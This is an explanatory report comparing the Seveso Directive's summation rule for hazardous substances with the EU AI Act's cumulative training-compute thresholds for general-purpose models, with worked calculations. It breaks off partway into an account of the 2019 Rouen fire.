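# Adding up hazardous substances and training compute: the Seveso summation rule and the counting of modified AI models

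## What do the two counting rules decide, and for whom?

European laws on chemical accidents and on artificial intelligence (AI) each use a total to determine who must take special precautions. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as the Seveso Directive, applies to sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. The operator of a site adds up those substances to find out whether the Directive applies and how strictly. Among other things, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on companies that develop large AI models. For these models, the total is the amount of computation used to train them. National authorities supervise the chemical sites, while the European Commission alone enforces the rules on these models.

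### Dangerous substances and the two Seveso tiers

The Seveso Directive is named after a town north of Milan where a chemical plant released a cloud containing dioxin in 1976. It is meant to prevent major accidents with dangerous substances and to limit the harm to people and the environment when one happens. The Directive defines a major accident as an event, such as a large emission, fire or explosion, that results from uncontrolled developments at a site and leads to serious immediate or delayed danger. Its exclusions, which other laws cover, include military sites, radiation hazards and transport outside the site. The present version replaced one from 1996. According to the European Parliament, Member States had until 31 May 2015 to write it into national law, and it has applied since the following day.

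*Directive 2012/18/EU* applies to establishments, meaning whole locations under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. Its Annex I lists named substances and broader categories of hazard, most with two qualifying quantities in tonnes. An establishment enters the lower tier at the smaller quantity and the upper tier at the larger one. The two quantities are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, 50 and 200 for anhydrous ammonia, 2,500 and 25,000 for petrol and similar fuels, and 0.3 and 0.75 for the poison gas phosgene.

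Operators in both tiers must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove this to the authority at any time. They send the authority a notification that lists the substances, their quantities and physical form, the activity on the site, and anything in the surroundings that could cause an accident or make one worse. They also write a major-accident prevention policy, put it into practice, and review it at least every five years.

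A site that goes from 24 to 25 tonnes of chlorine enters the upper tier, which places more duties on its operator. The operator must produce a safety report showing that it has identified the possible accident scenarios, taken measures against them, and built and maintained the installations with adequate safety. It must also draw up an emergency plan for the inside of the site and give the public authorities the information they need to write one for the outside. People whom an accident could affect must receive instructions on what to do, without having to ask. Inspectors visit at least once a year, compared with at least once every three years in the lower tier, unless the authority has set its own programme after a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

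The Directive's summation rule divides the quantity of each substance by its own qualifying quantity and adds the resulting fractions. The rule can therefore cover some dangerous sites that would be missed if each substance were tested separately. For example, a site with 9 tonnes of chlorine and 45 tonnes of ammonia, both toxic gases, holds just under the lower-tier quantity of each. Tested separately, neither amount would bring the site under the Directive, even though the combined stock is more dangerous than either part.

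### How developers train a model, and what a FLOP is

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the adjustable numbers inside it, often many billions of them, and they determine what output the model gives for a given input. Training means adjusting the weights. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model, and can also train it further, which is why several companies may work on the same model one after another. Six terms cover most of what they do:

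- Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model acquires general abilities from a huge body of text or other data, typically by predicting what comes next.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, by examples or by reinforcement learning.
- In reinforcement learning the model makes attempts at a task, a scoring method rewards the better ones, and training shifts the weights towards them.
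- Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated.
- Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs or internal signals of another.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into one, for instance by averaging them.

All of these except some simple forms of merging require a great deal of arithmetic, which is counted in FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the number of FLOPs that went into a model. It is a total, not a speed, although hardware makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need a little over three years to perform 10^23 operations and about 317 years to perform 10^25. Developers reach these totals in weeks or months by running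 thousands of chips at once.

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a test for this. They explain that nobody can write a precise list of those tasks, and that the many companies that have to classify their own models need a test that is simple to check. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single threshold accounts for both.

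Developers can also estimate training compute before a large run begins, because they must reserve chips in advance, whereas they can't test a model's abilities until there is a model to test. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and it may change its approach later. In one of its examples, a model that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, even though its training used 10^24 FLOP, far above the first threshold.

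### The two levels of the AI Act

The first level begins at 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion weights on a large amount of data. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds this threshold and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The criterion is only indicative, and there can be exceptions in both directions. For example, a model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it is capable enough.

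The duties at this level fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops the model or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever in the world it is based. The text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model's weights openly under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model belongs to the second level.

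That second level is for models with systemic risk, the Act's most demanding class, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act itself sets the threshold for this level. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate the risks it poses at European level, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

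The 10^25 FLOP threshold creates a presumption, which the provider may contest by arguing that its model does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof and must keep meeting its duties in the meantime, and the Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason to take a model out of the class. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. An operator over a Seveso threshold has no comparable chance to argue that its particular site does not present a major-accident risk. If a substance proves incapable in practice of causing a major accident, the Commission can propose legislation to exclude it, but its tonnage still counts until that legislation passes.

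Models need an aggregation rule for much the same reason as chemical sites, since the total can build up in stages. A company might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and later 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage passes the second threshold alone, but together they do, at 1.1 × 10^25. The Act therefore refers to the cumulative amount of computation, and the European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model from the start of the large pretraining run, before or after release, as development of the same model.

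Counting is harder when a different company modifies the model, because somebody else has already done most of the computation. If all of that earlier computation counted against the new company, a small firm that briefly fine-tuned a large model would owe the full set of duties. If none of it counted, a company could thoroughly rebuild a model and nobody would have to document what the later training had added. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission counts a modifier as a provider only if the modifier's own compute is greater than a third of the original model's.

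### The law as it stands in December 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

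It began using them quickly. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, sent providers its first formal requests for information. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, who acts as a representative for providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests suggest that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked their models' level themselves.

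The first substantive amendment to the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement began, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Most of it concerns AI systems in sensitive uses such as employment, where it postpones many duties. It changes very little for general-purpose models. In the chapter that governs them, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaces only the paragraph on codes of practice, the voluntary documents that describe how a provider can comply. The Commission now judges whether a code is adequate, after consulting a board of Member State representatives. Previously, the AI Office and that board shared this task. The Commission also loses its power under that paragraph to give a code general validity across the Union. The 10^25 FLOP threshold, the notification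 procedure and the duties at both levels are unchanged.

Whether the threshold should have stayed unchanged is disputed. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dates from 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. He added that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Act lets the Commission amend the number without a new law, so that it keeps up with the state of the art.

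The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which contain both the 10^23 FLOP criterion and the one-third criterion, date from 18 July 2025. A law-firm note of 30 July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives their date as 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The Commission's publication page has the 2025 date and still showed no revision in May 2026, so an April revision is very unlikely. The July 2026 date is probably an error in the year, since the day and month match the original and 18 July 2026 was a Saturday.

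The guidelines set out how the European Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The one-third criterion therefore has less legal force than the Seveso summation rule, which is part of the Directive itself. If the Commission treats a company as a provider because it crossed the one-third threshold, the company could still argue in court that the correct threshold under the Act is different.

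## How does the Seveso rule add up different substances?

The summation rule is note 4 to Annex I of the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). The arithmetic is short. Most of the operator's work is deciding beforehand what each substance counts as, how many tonnes of it count, and which limit to divide by. Notes 2, 3, 5 and 6 to the same annex govern those decisions, and a mistake in any decision can put a site in the wrong tier.

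The notes leave some cases open, which authorities in different countries could settle differently. To prevent this, the European Commission's staff and a group of experts agreed on a set of answers, published as the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018). The answers are not an official position of the Commission, and nobody can cite them as an official position in court.

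### Finding the limit for each substance

Part 1 of Annex I sorts substances by hazard. Section H covers health hazards, section P physical hazards such as fire and explosion, section E hazards to the aquatic environment, and section O a few others. Part 2 names 48 substances or groups of substances and gives them their own qualifying quantities, which replace those of Part 1. Chlorine is a toxic gas and would otherwise fall in category H2, with qualifying quantities of 50 and 200 tonnes, but Part 2 lowers them to 10 and 25 tonnes. A named substance can also have higher quantities. Oxygen has 200 and 2,000 tonnes, while oxidising gases without an entry of their own have 50 and 200.

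For a substance that Part 2 does not name, the operator needs its classification under Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008, the EU law on classifying and labelling chemicals. The EU has agreed a harmonised classification for many substances. *COMAH 2015* (Mallafrè Garcia, Fraser and Wilday, 2015), a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory on the British version of the Seveso rules, advises operators to treat a hazard as absent if the harmonised entry does not mention it, rather than suspect that data were missing. The paper's reason is that the EU considered every type of hazard when it agreed the entry.

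Category H2 covers acute toxicity category 2 by any route of exposure, and category 3 by inhalation. A substance that is in category 3 only because it is poisonous when swallowed belongs in H2 only if it can't be classified for either inhalation or skin contact, for example because data is lacking. People near an accident are far more likely to inhale or touch a chemical than to swallow it. For mixtures, Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues suggest using this exception when more than 1% of the inhalation and skin data is missing.

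Some entries in Part 2 cover several substances, and the Seveso Expert Group counts everything under such an entry as one item. Seventeen carcinogens share limits of 0.5 and 2 tonnes, so a site with 1.2 tonnes of one and 1 tonne of another is in the upper tier, although it holds less than 2 tonnes of each.

The entry for dioxins and furans also weights its members by toxicity. The most toxic dioxin, TCDD, counts in full, while OCDD, which is much less toxic, counts at 0.0003 of its weight. Since the limit is one kilogram of TCDD equivalent, a site could hold more than three tonnes of OCDD before reaching it.

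A few named substances, such as methyl isocyanate (0.15 tonnes), have only an upper-tier limit. On the group's reading, a site that holds only methyl isocyanate has no duties below 0.15 tonnes and has the duties of both tiers at or above that amount.

### Mixtures, waste and heated liquids

Under note 2, a mixture counts as the pure substance as long as it stays within the concentration limits that the classification law sets for its properties. This rule is hard to apply to a substance like methanol, which is both toxic and flammable and has a different concentration limit for each property. The Seveso Expert Group resolves this by counting a solution as methanol only while it has all of methanol's hazard classifications. A solution can lose a classification because its concentration is below a legal limit or because a property such as flammability has actually changed.

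If a mixture falls under an entry, the operator counts its whole weight. The entry for carcinogens includes mixtures that contain more than 5% of a listed carcinogen. Ten tonnes of a 6% solution of hydrazine, one of the seventeen carcinogens listed, contain only 0.6 tonnes of hydrazine, but the operator has to enter 10 tonnes, five times the upper-tier limit. The entry would not apply to a 4% solution. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)624* (2001), which accompanied an earlier amendment, gives the reason for the 5% cut-off. Without it, solutions as weak as 0.1% would have counted as the pure substance, including the hydrazine solutions of about 1% that water treatment plants typically use. For fireworks and other explosive articles, however, the operator enters only the explosive content, provided that the amount is known.

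It is less clear whether a named substance keeps its own limit in a mixture. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues conclude that it generally does not. They say the operator should classify the mixture by its own hazards and use the limits in Part 1, unless the annex specifies a concentration, as it does for formaldehyde at 90% or more, or the product is an industrial grade close to 100% pure. The Seveso Expert Group is more willing to keep the named limit. For example, it still counts a solution as methanol if the solution has all of methanol's classifications. The group's reading is closer to the wording of note 2.

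Waste is often hard to classify. Note 5 covers substances, including waste, that fall outside the classification law but could cause a comparable accident under the conditions on the site. The operator provisionally assigns them to the most similar category or named substance. In its answers, the group suggests using whatever is known about the waste, such as its origin, test results, practical experience or transport classification. Contaminated soil counts if a site stores or processes it, but soil still in the ground does not bring a site under the Directive.

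The same liquid can also fall into different categories depending on how a site keeps it. Most flammable liquids belong in category P5c, with limits of 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes. They belong in P5b, with limits of 50 and 200, if they are kept at a high pressure or temperature that could lead to a major accident, and in P5a, with limits of 10 and 50, if they are kept above their boiling point. The Seveso Expert Group considered a site with 5,000 tonnes of the solvent o-xylene at normal temperature, 10 tonnes under elevated pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes in use above the boiling point. The operator treats these as three different substances. For the upper tier, the sum is 5,000/50,000 + 10/200 + 5/50 = 0.25, so the site stays in the lower tier, where the 5,000 tonnes alone are enough to place it. If the strictest category applied to all 5,015 tonnes, the site would be at about a hundred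 times the upper-tier limit. If conditions fluctuate, the group advises assuming the worst-case conditions.

### Quantities that the operator leaves out

Note 3 defines the quantity to count as the largest amount that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time. An operator cannot use a yearly average instead, and the Seveso Expert Group points out that a site that exceeds a limit only briefly is not exempt.

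Under the 2% exclusion in the same note, an operator ignores a dangerous substance if the amount is no more than 2% of the relevant qualifying quantity and it is located where it cannot set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine, 2% of the lower-tier limit is 200 kilograms. The operator leaves out a 150-kilogram stock in an isolated building, but might have to count the same stock if it is beside a tank of flammable gas.

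The exclusion also applies to part of a larger stock. The note refers to substances present "only" in small quantities, which could mean that a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine in its main store must also count all the cylinders it keeps elsewhere. The group takes "only" to refer to the quantity under consideration, so the operator may leave out the 150 kilograms in the isolated building.

The quantity of a substance with two hazards can be above 2% of one limit and below 2% of the other. Suppose a site holds 3 tonnes of a substance that is toxic (category H2) and harmful to aquatic life (category E2). The lower-tier limits are 50 and 200 tonnes, so 2% is 1 tonne for the health hazard and 4 tonnes for the environmental one. If the location condition is met, the Seveso Expert Group would count the 3 tonnes towards the site's health hazards but not its environmental hazards.

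The annex sets no limit on how many small stocks an operator can leave out. Fifty substances, each at exactly 2% of its limit, would add up to 1, yet the operator can leave out all fifty if each is in a safe enough place. The location condition is therefore a large part of what keeps the exclusion from becoming a loophole. The exclusion affects only whether the Directive applies and in which tier. Once a site has to produce a safety report, the operator must mention even the small isolated stocks in it and explain why they do not present a major-accident hazard.

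### One formula, three sums

With classifications, quantities and limits settled, the operator first compares each substance with its own limit. If any substance reaches its upper-tier limit, the site is in the upper tier and there is nothing to add. Otherwise the operator adds up the fractions, with q for each quantity and Q for its limit:

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + …

A total of 1 or more puts the site in the tier whose limits the operator used. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues recommend starting with the upper-tier limits and using the lower-tier ones only if the total is below 1. The order matters because a site whose individual stocks exceed only the lower-tier limits may still belong in the upper tier. For example, a site with 12 tonnes of chlorine and 120 tonnes of another toxic substance in category H2 exceeds the lower-tier limit for each but reaches neither upper-tier limit. Its upper-tier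 sum is 12/25 + 120/200 = 1.08, which puts it in the upper tier.

The operator does not put everything on the site into one sum. Note 4 requires separate sums for three groups of hazards:

- The health sum contains substances in categories H1 to H3, together with named substances that have an equivalent toxicity classification.
- The physical sum contains categories P1 to P8, together with named substances that are explosive, flammable, oxidising or otherwise physically hazardous in the ways those categories describe.
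- The environmental sum contains categories E1 and E2, together with named substances that have an equivalent classification for aquatic toxicity.

It is enough for one of the three to reach 1. They are not added to each other.

A substance with several hazards counts in every sum that covers one of them. White phosphorus, for example, catches fire on contact with air, is toxic, and is very toxic to aquatic life. Part 2 does not list it by name, so the operator uses the limits for its three hazard categories, P7, H2 and E1. At the lower tier, forty tonnes add 40/50 = 0.8 to the physical sum, 0.8 to the health sum and 40/100 = 0.4 to the environmental sum.

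When a substance has two classifications within the same group, note 6 requires the operator to use the lower limit. In an example from Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues, a substance is both a flammable liquid in P5c, with a lower-tier limit of 5,000 tonnes, and a self-reactive substance in P6b, with a limit of 50 tonnes. The operator divides the quantity in tonnes by 50 and counts the substance once in the physical sum. For the initial comparison with a single limit, note 6 also requires the operator to use the lowest limit among all the substance's classifications.

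A named substance keeps its own limit in every sum that includes it. The Seveso Expert Group gives the example of x tonnes of chlorine, y tonnes of other toxic substances in H2 and z tonnes of substances in E1. At the lower tier, the health sum is x/10 + y/50 and the environmental sum is x/10 + z/100. Dividing the chlorine by H2's 50-tonne limit instead of its own 10-tonne limit would be wrong, because it would count each tonne at only a fifth of what the annex requires.

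The method is the same when every substance is named. In the group's example of 4 tonnes each of ethylene oxide and propylene oxide, the lower-tier sum is 4/5 + 4/5 = 1.6.

The summation rule does not cover the "other hazards" in section O, which include substances that react violently with water and substances that give off toxic gas on contact with it. Note 4 does not include section O in any of its three groups, so these substances count only against their own limits. A site could hold 90 tonnes of a substance in category O1, whose lower-tier limit is 100 tonnes, and 45 tonnes of another in O3, whose limit is 50 tonnes. Each quantity is 0.9 of its limit, but no rule adds the two fractions, so the site would remain outside the Directive, provided that neither substance is also classified in section H, P or E.

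### A worked example

A site might hold 6 tonnes of chlorine, 25 tonnes of a toxic substance in category H2 and 1,000 tonnes of a flammable liquid in category P5c. Neither the toxic substance nor the liquid has any other relevant classification. The lower-tier limits are 10, 50 and 5,000 tonnes respectively, and the upper-tier limits are 25, 200 and 50,000 tonnes. No substance reaches either of its limits, so whether the Seveso rules cover the site, and in which tier, depends on the sums.

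Chlorine belongs in the health, physical and environmental sums, although Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues leave it out of the physical one. The list of hazardous substances in the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)'s *Medical Devices Regulation* gives chlorine's EU classification as a category 1 oxidising gas, meaning that it can make other materials burn more readily, and as acutely toxic in category 3. An entry in ECHA's *Notified classification and labelling according to CLP criteria* specifies that the toxicity is by inhalation and adds acute aquatic toxicity in category 1. Chlorine counts towards the physical sum because note 4 includes named substances that are oxidising gases.

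| | Health | Physical | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower tier** | | | |
| Chlorine, 6 t | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Toxic substance (H2), 25 t | 25/50 = 0.5 | – | – |
| Flammable liquid (P5c), 1,000 t | – | 1,000/5,000 = 0.2 | – |
| Sum | **1.1** | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Upper tier** | | | |
| Chlorine, 6 t | 6/25 = 0.24 | 6/25 = 0.24 | 6/25 = 0.24 |
| Toxic substance (H2), 25 t | 25/200 = 0.125 | – | – |
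| Flammable liquid (P5c), 1,000 t | – | 1,000/50,000 = 0.02 | – |
| Sum | 0.365 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The lower-tier health sum is 1.1, so the site is in the lower tier, even though each of its three stocks is well below its own limit. All the upper-tier sums are far below 1, so the operator does not need a safety report.

The 1,000 tonnes of flammable liquid are exactly 2% of the upper-tier limit. If the tank stood where it could not set off an accident elsewhere on the site, the operator would leave the liquid out of the upper-tier calculation, and the physical sum would fall from 0.26 to 0.24. The liquid would still count for the lower tier, where 2% of the limit is 100 tonnes.

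The sums also show how much of one substance a site can hold alongside the others before it enters a tier. With 6 tonnes of chlorine on the site, 20 tonnes of the toxic substance bring it into the lower tier, instead of 50, and 152 tonnes bring it into the upper tier, instead of 200. The disagreement over chlorine doesn't affect this site, but it could affect another. At a site with the same 6 tonnes of chlorine and 2,000 tonnes of the flammable liquid, the lower-tier physical sum would be exactly 1 if chlorine counted and 0.4 if it did not.

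A single sum without groups would give 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.3 for the lower tier and 0.385 for the upper. The site would be in the same tier, but the total would no longer show which kind of accident to worry about. The two methods give different results if the site holds 15 tonnes of the toxic substance instead of 25. The health sum is then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, the physical sum remains 0.8 and the environmental sum 0.6, so the site is outside the Directive. The single sum would be 1.1, which would bring the site under the Directive because it adds the risk of fire to the risk of poisoning.

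### How the rule reached its present form

Much of this procedure dates from the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), which already had an addition rule and the 2% exclusion with its location condition. That directive put substances toxic to people and substances toxic to aquatic life in the same sum. By 2001 the European Commission had acknowledged that the rule caused many questions and misunderstandings, and had proposed to rewrite it more clearly.

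It also proposed to separate the two kinds of toxicity because the hazards are dissimilar. Adding them together would also have brought an unreasonable number of extra sites under the Directive, especially as the EU was still classifying more substances as dangerous to the environment. The same proposal lowered the limits for these substances, which would have made a joint sum stricter still. For those very toxic to aquatic life, the lower-tier limit fell from 200 to 100 tonnes, so each tonne counted twice as much towards the sum. A site with 30 tonnes of a toxic substance and 50 tonnes of a different one that harms aquatic life would have reached 30/50 + 50/100 = 1.1 in a joint sum, whereas the separate totals are 0.6 and 0.5, both below 1.

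The European Union's *Directive 2003/105/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) adopted the separation and introduced the present layout, with one sum each for toxicity, flammability and toxicity to the environment. *The Amendment of the Seveso Directive and Proposed Changes* (Bosworth, 2004), a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes that operators also now had to include a substance with several dangerous properties in every sum that applied to it. The reform thus made the rule more lenient for sites where different substances posed different kinds of hazard, and stricter for sites where one substance combined them.

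The 2012 Directive mainly adapted the annex to the new classification law. The groups became health, physical and environmental hazards, and under note 6 the lowest limit within a group now applies. The 2003 instruction was to use the limit for the classification concerned, which was unclear when a substance had two classifications in the same group. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues describe the calculations as essentially unchanged, but add that people in industry still found them confusing. The gap for "other hazards" also predates 2012, since the three sums in the previous annex left out a similar category for substances that react dangerously with water.

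Each fraction in the sum compares a quantity with a limit, and officials set some of these limits partly on practical and political grounds. Two sites with the same sum therefore need not be equally dangerous. For the carcinogens, the European Commission explained that a principle of equal harm would have led to limits of about 5 and 20 tonnes, the same as for very toxic substances. It chose values ten times lower because of public concern and incomplete scientific data. For petrol and similar fuels, a technical working group had recommended 2,000 and 5,000 tonnes, but the Commission proposed 2,500 and 25,000 after hearing that the stricter limits would burden industry and the authorities too much. Both choices are still in the annex.

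### How many sites depend on the sum

Reaching a sum of 1 can be expensive. Bosworth reports estimates that a British site newly entering the lower tier would spend about £17,000 on analysing its hazards and writing its prevention policy, and a further £160,000 on the safety improvements that followed. For a site entering directly at the upper tier, the estimates were £135,000 and £376,000.

The British impact studies don't show how many sites bear such costs only because of the summation rule. In 2004 the Health and Safety Executive counted about 360 upper-tier and 800 lower-tier sites. It expected the 2003 amendment to bring between 215 and 230 sites under the rules or move them up a tier. Bosworth divides these sites by type of substance, such as 65 for carcinogens and 52 for substances dangerous to the environment, but gives no separate figure for the change in the summation rule.

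Wilday, Fraser and colleagues, in *Estimating possible impact of the Seveso III Directive for the UK*, came closer to the necessary data. Using a survey of what British sites actually held, they compared each quantity with its limit and judged whether the new toxicity categories would change a site's tier. From the 188 sites with good enough data, they estimated the effect on all 940 then covered. About 33 sites would enter and 18 or 19 would leave. These figures combine sites where a single substance crosses its limit with sites where only the total does. Someone would have to recheck the same inventories to separate the two, looking at every site with a sum of at least 1 to see whether any one substance reaches its limit alone.

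## Which stocks count as being on the same site?

The summation rule adds only the stocks within one establishment, so the result depends on where the establishment ends. Suppose two companies on adjoining plots each hold 9 tonnes of chlorine. Each is below the lower-tier limit of 10 tonnes, and if they hold nothing else, neither has any duties under the Seveso Directive. If one company bought the other and ran both plots, the danger to people living nearby would not change, but the plots would form a single establishment with 18 tonnes, and the Directive would apply.

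### One operator, one location

An establishment can contain several installations, and the European Union's definition also includes shared or related infrastructure and activities. An installation is a technical unit within the establishment, above or below ground, together with the pipework, private railway sidings, docks and warehouses it needs. A company therefore can't stay below a limit by spreading a substance over several production halls on the same site.

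The operator is the person or company that operates or controls the establishment or an installation. National law can extend this to anyone who has been delegated decisive power over its technical functioning. None of these definitions depends on who owns the substances. If a chemical company keeps its drums in a warehouse that another firm runs, the drums count towards the warehouse firm's total.

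It can be hard to tell who controls the tanks at a location. A company might transfer half its tanks to a subsidiary so that each half is below the limit. If the parent company still ran both halves, an authority could argue that the parent was the operator of the whole location. If the subsidiary ran its own tanks, there would probably be two establishments. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) was meant to clarify the definitions of "establishment" and "operator", but the adopted text contains no test of how independent two companies have to be. Any total covering all of one AI developer's models would need such a test too.

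The word "location" is also open to interpretation. The definition sets no maximum distance and has no rule for two plants with the same operator that are separated by a road or someone else's land. A shared pipeline or storage area would be an argument for treating them as one establishment.

### What counts as present

The operator counts the largest quantity likely to be present within the boundary at any one time. The Seveso Expert Group mentions anticipated quantities, storage capacities and permitted quantities as ways to determine this, and leaves the choice to national practice and the nature of the site. The choice can decide whether the Directive applies. For example, a tank that can hold 12 tonnes of chlorine, but which the operator never fills beyond 9, is above the lower-tier limit by capacity but not by anticipated quantity.

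Operators must tell the authority in advance about any significant increase or decrease in the quantity of hazardous substances. The Seveso Expert Group considers 10% a reasonable threshold in many cases, but a smaller change may be significant at a site with very large stocks. A site enters or leaves the Directive's scope even if its stocks cross the limit only briefly. The group suggests that an operator whose stocks fall below the limit for a short time may wish to keep complying, to avoid resubmitting the notification and safety report when stocks recover.

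Goods in transit are a harder case, because the Directive excludes transport and the temporary storage directly related to it. One warehouse in the group's answers held 20 tonnes of substances in the most toxic category, H1, of which 16 tonnes were supposedly in transit. The Directive applies from 5 tonnes of H1 substances, and the upper tier starts at 20. The warehouse is in the upper tier when all 20 tonnes are counted, but if the operator could leave out the 16 tonnes, the remaining 4 would be too little for the Directive to apply.

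The group counts all 20. The exclusion covers only storage outside establishments, and a warehouse whose purpose is to store dangerous substances is an establishment. Drums may leave after a few days, but others replace them, so the hazard is continuous. By contrast, a tank wagon waiting in a public marshalling yard falls under the exclusion.

The group treats aircraft differently. An airport operator counts the kerosene in its storage tanks and distribution network, but not the fuel in aircraft on the ground. The group's stronger reason is that aviation safety is outside the scope of the Directive. Its other reason is that aircraft are there only for a limited time. This is hard to reconcile with its answers on warehouses and brief excesses, and at a busy airport other aircraft soon replace those that leave.

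### Substances that do not exist yet

An operator may also have to count substances that nobody has brought to the site. Under the Directive, a dangerous substance counts as present if it is reasonable to foresee that it could form when a process, including storage, goes out of control. The dioxin that escaped from the factory at Seveso formed this way, in a chemical reaction that overheated.

Phosphorus pentasulphide, a solid used to make lubricant additives, is another example. It forms hydrogen sulphide on contact with water, according to *Fire on two industrial sites with adjoining storage areas* (2021) by BARPI, the French environment ministry's bureau for analysing industrial accidents. Hydrogen sulphide is a toxic gas with its own entry in Annex I and limits of 5 and 20 tonnes. About 6.5 tonnes of the solid would produce 5 tonnes of the gas if it all reacted. The operator has to judge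 whether a reaction on that scale is reasonable to foresee.

The definition adds that the quantities must be "equal to or exceeding the qualifying quantities". These words cannot apply to stocks already on the site, because the summation rule exists to add up stocks below their limits. They probably apply only to substances that might form. If so, a substance that could form only in amounts below its own limit would not count towards the sum.

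This could matter at a site that stores 6 tonnes of chlorine and also holds bleach and acid, which could release another 5 tonnes of chlorine if someone mixed them by accident. If the operator compares the 5 tonnes with the 10-tonne limit separately, they do not count. If the operator first adds them to the stored chlorine, the total is 11 tonnes and the site is in the lower tier. The wording supports the first reading slightly better, but the second fits the rule's purpose better, because both amounts could escape in the same accident.

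### Why the neighbours' stocks stay out of the sum

The annex to the European Union's 1996 directive stated that the qualifying quantities "relate to each establishment". An establishment must be under one operator's control, so another company's tanks are left out of the sum, however close they are.

There is a good practical reason not to pool the stocks of neighbouring operators. An operator can take safety measures for its own tanks and prove to the authority that it has done so, but it has no right to inspect a neighbour's tanks or limit what they contain. If the law pooled the stocks, a company could enter the upper tier because the firm next door had bought another tank, and would then have to write a safety report about equipment it did not control.

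The Directive deals with neighbouring establishments through its rules on domino effects, where an accident at one site causes or worsens an accident at another. These rules add duties but don't change any establishment's tier. The authority must identify establishments whose closeness and stocks could make a major accident more likely or more serious. Their operators must then exchange information and take the overall hazard into account in their prevention policies, safety reports and internal emergency plans, as appropriate. They must also cooperate in informing the public and neighbouring sites, and in supplying information for the external emergency plan.

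Some neighbouring sites fall outside the Directive. The 2010 proposal extended the operator's notification to include them, and the European Commission described the exchange of information with neighbours, covered or not, as the key aim of the domino rule. In the adopted version, the operator must give details of sites outside the Directive "where available", and the authority must pass on any additional information the operator needs.

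The domino rule still depends on the sum, because the authority identifies only groups of lower-tier and upper-tier establishments. The two companies with 9 tonnes of chlorine each are in neither tier, so under this rule the authority would not have to identify them as a group and they would not have to exchange information, even though their combined stock is almost twice the lower-tier limit. If one of them held 10 tonnes, it would have to consider the other in its notification, but the other would still have no Seveso duties of its own.

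### The fire at Rouen

On 26 September 2019 a fire in the French city of Rouen burned on both sides of such a boundary. Lubrizol, which makes additives for lubricants, had a factory on one side, and NL Logistique, a subsidiary of the transport company Normandie Logistique, ran four warehouses on the other. The two storage areas adjoined, and some of Lubrizol's outdoor containers stood less than 10 metres from the nearest buildings.

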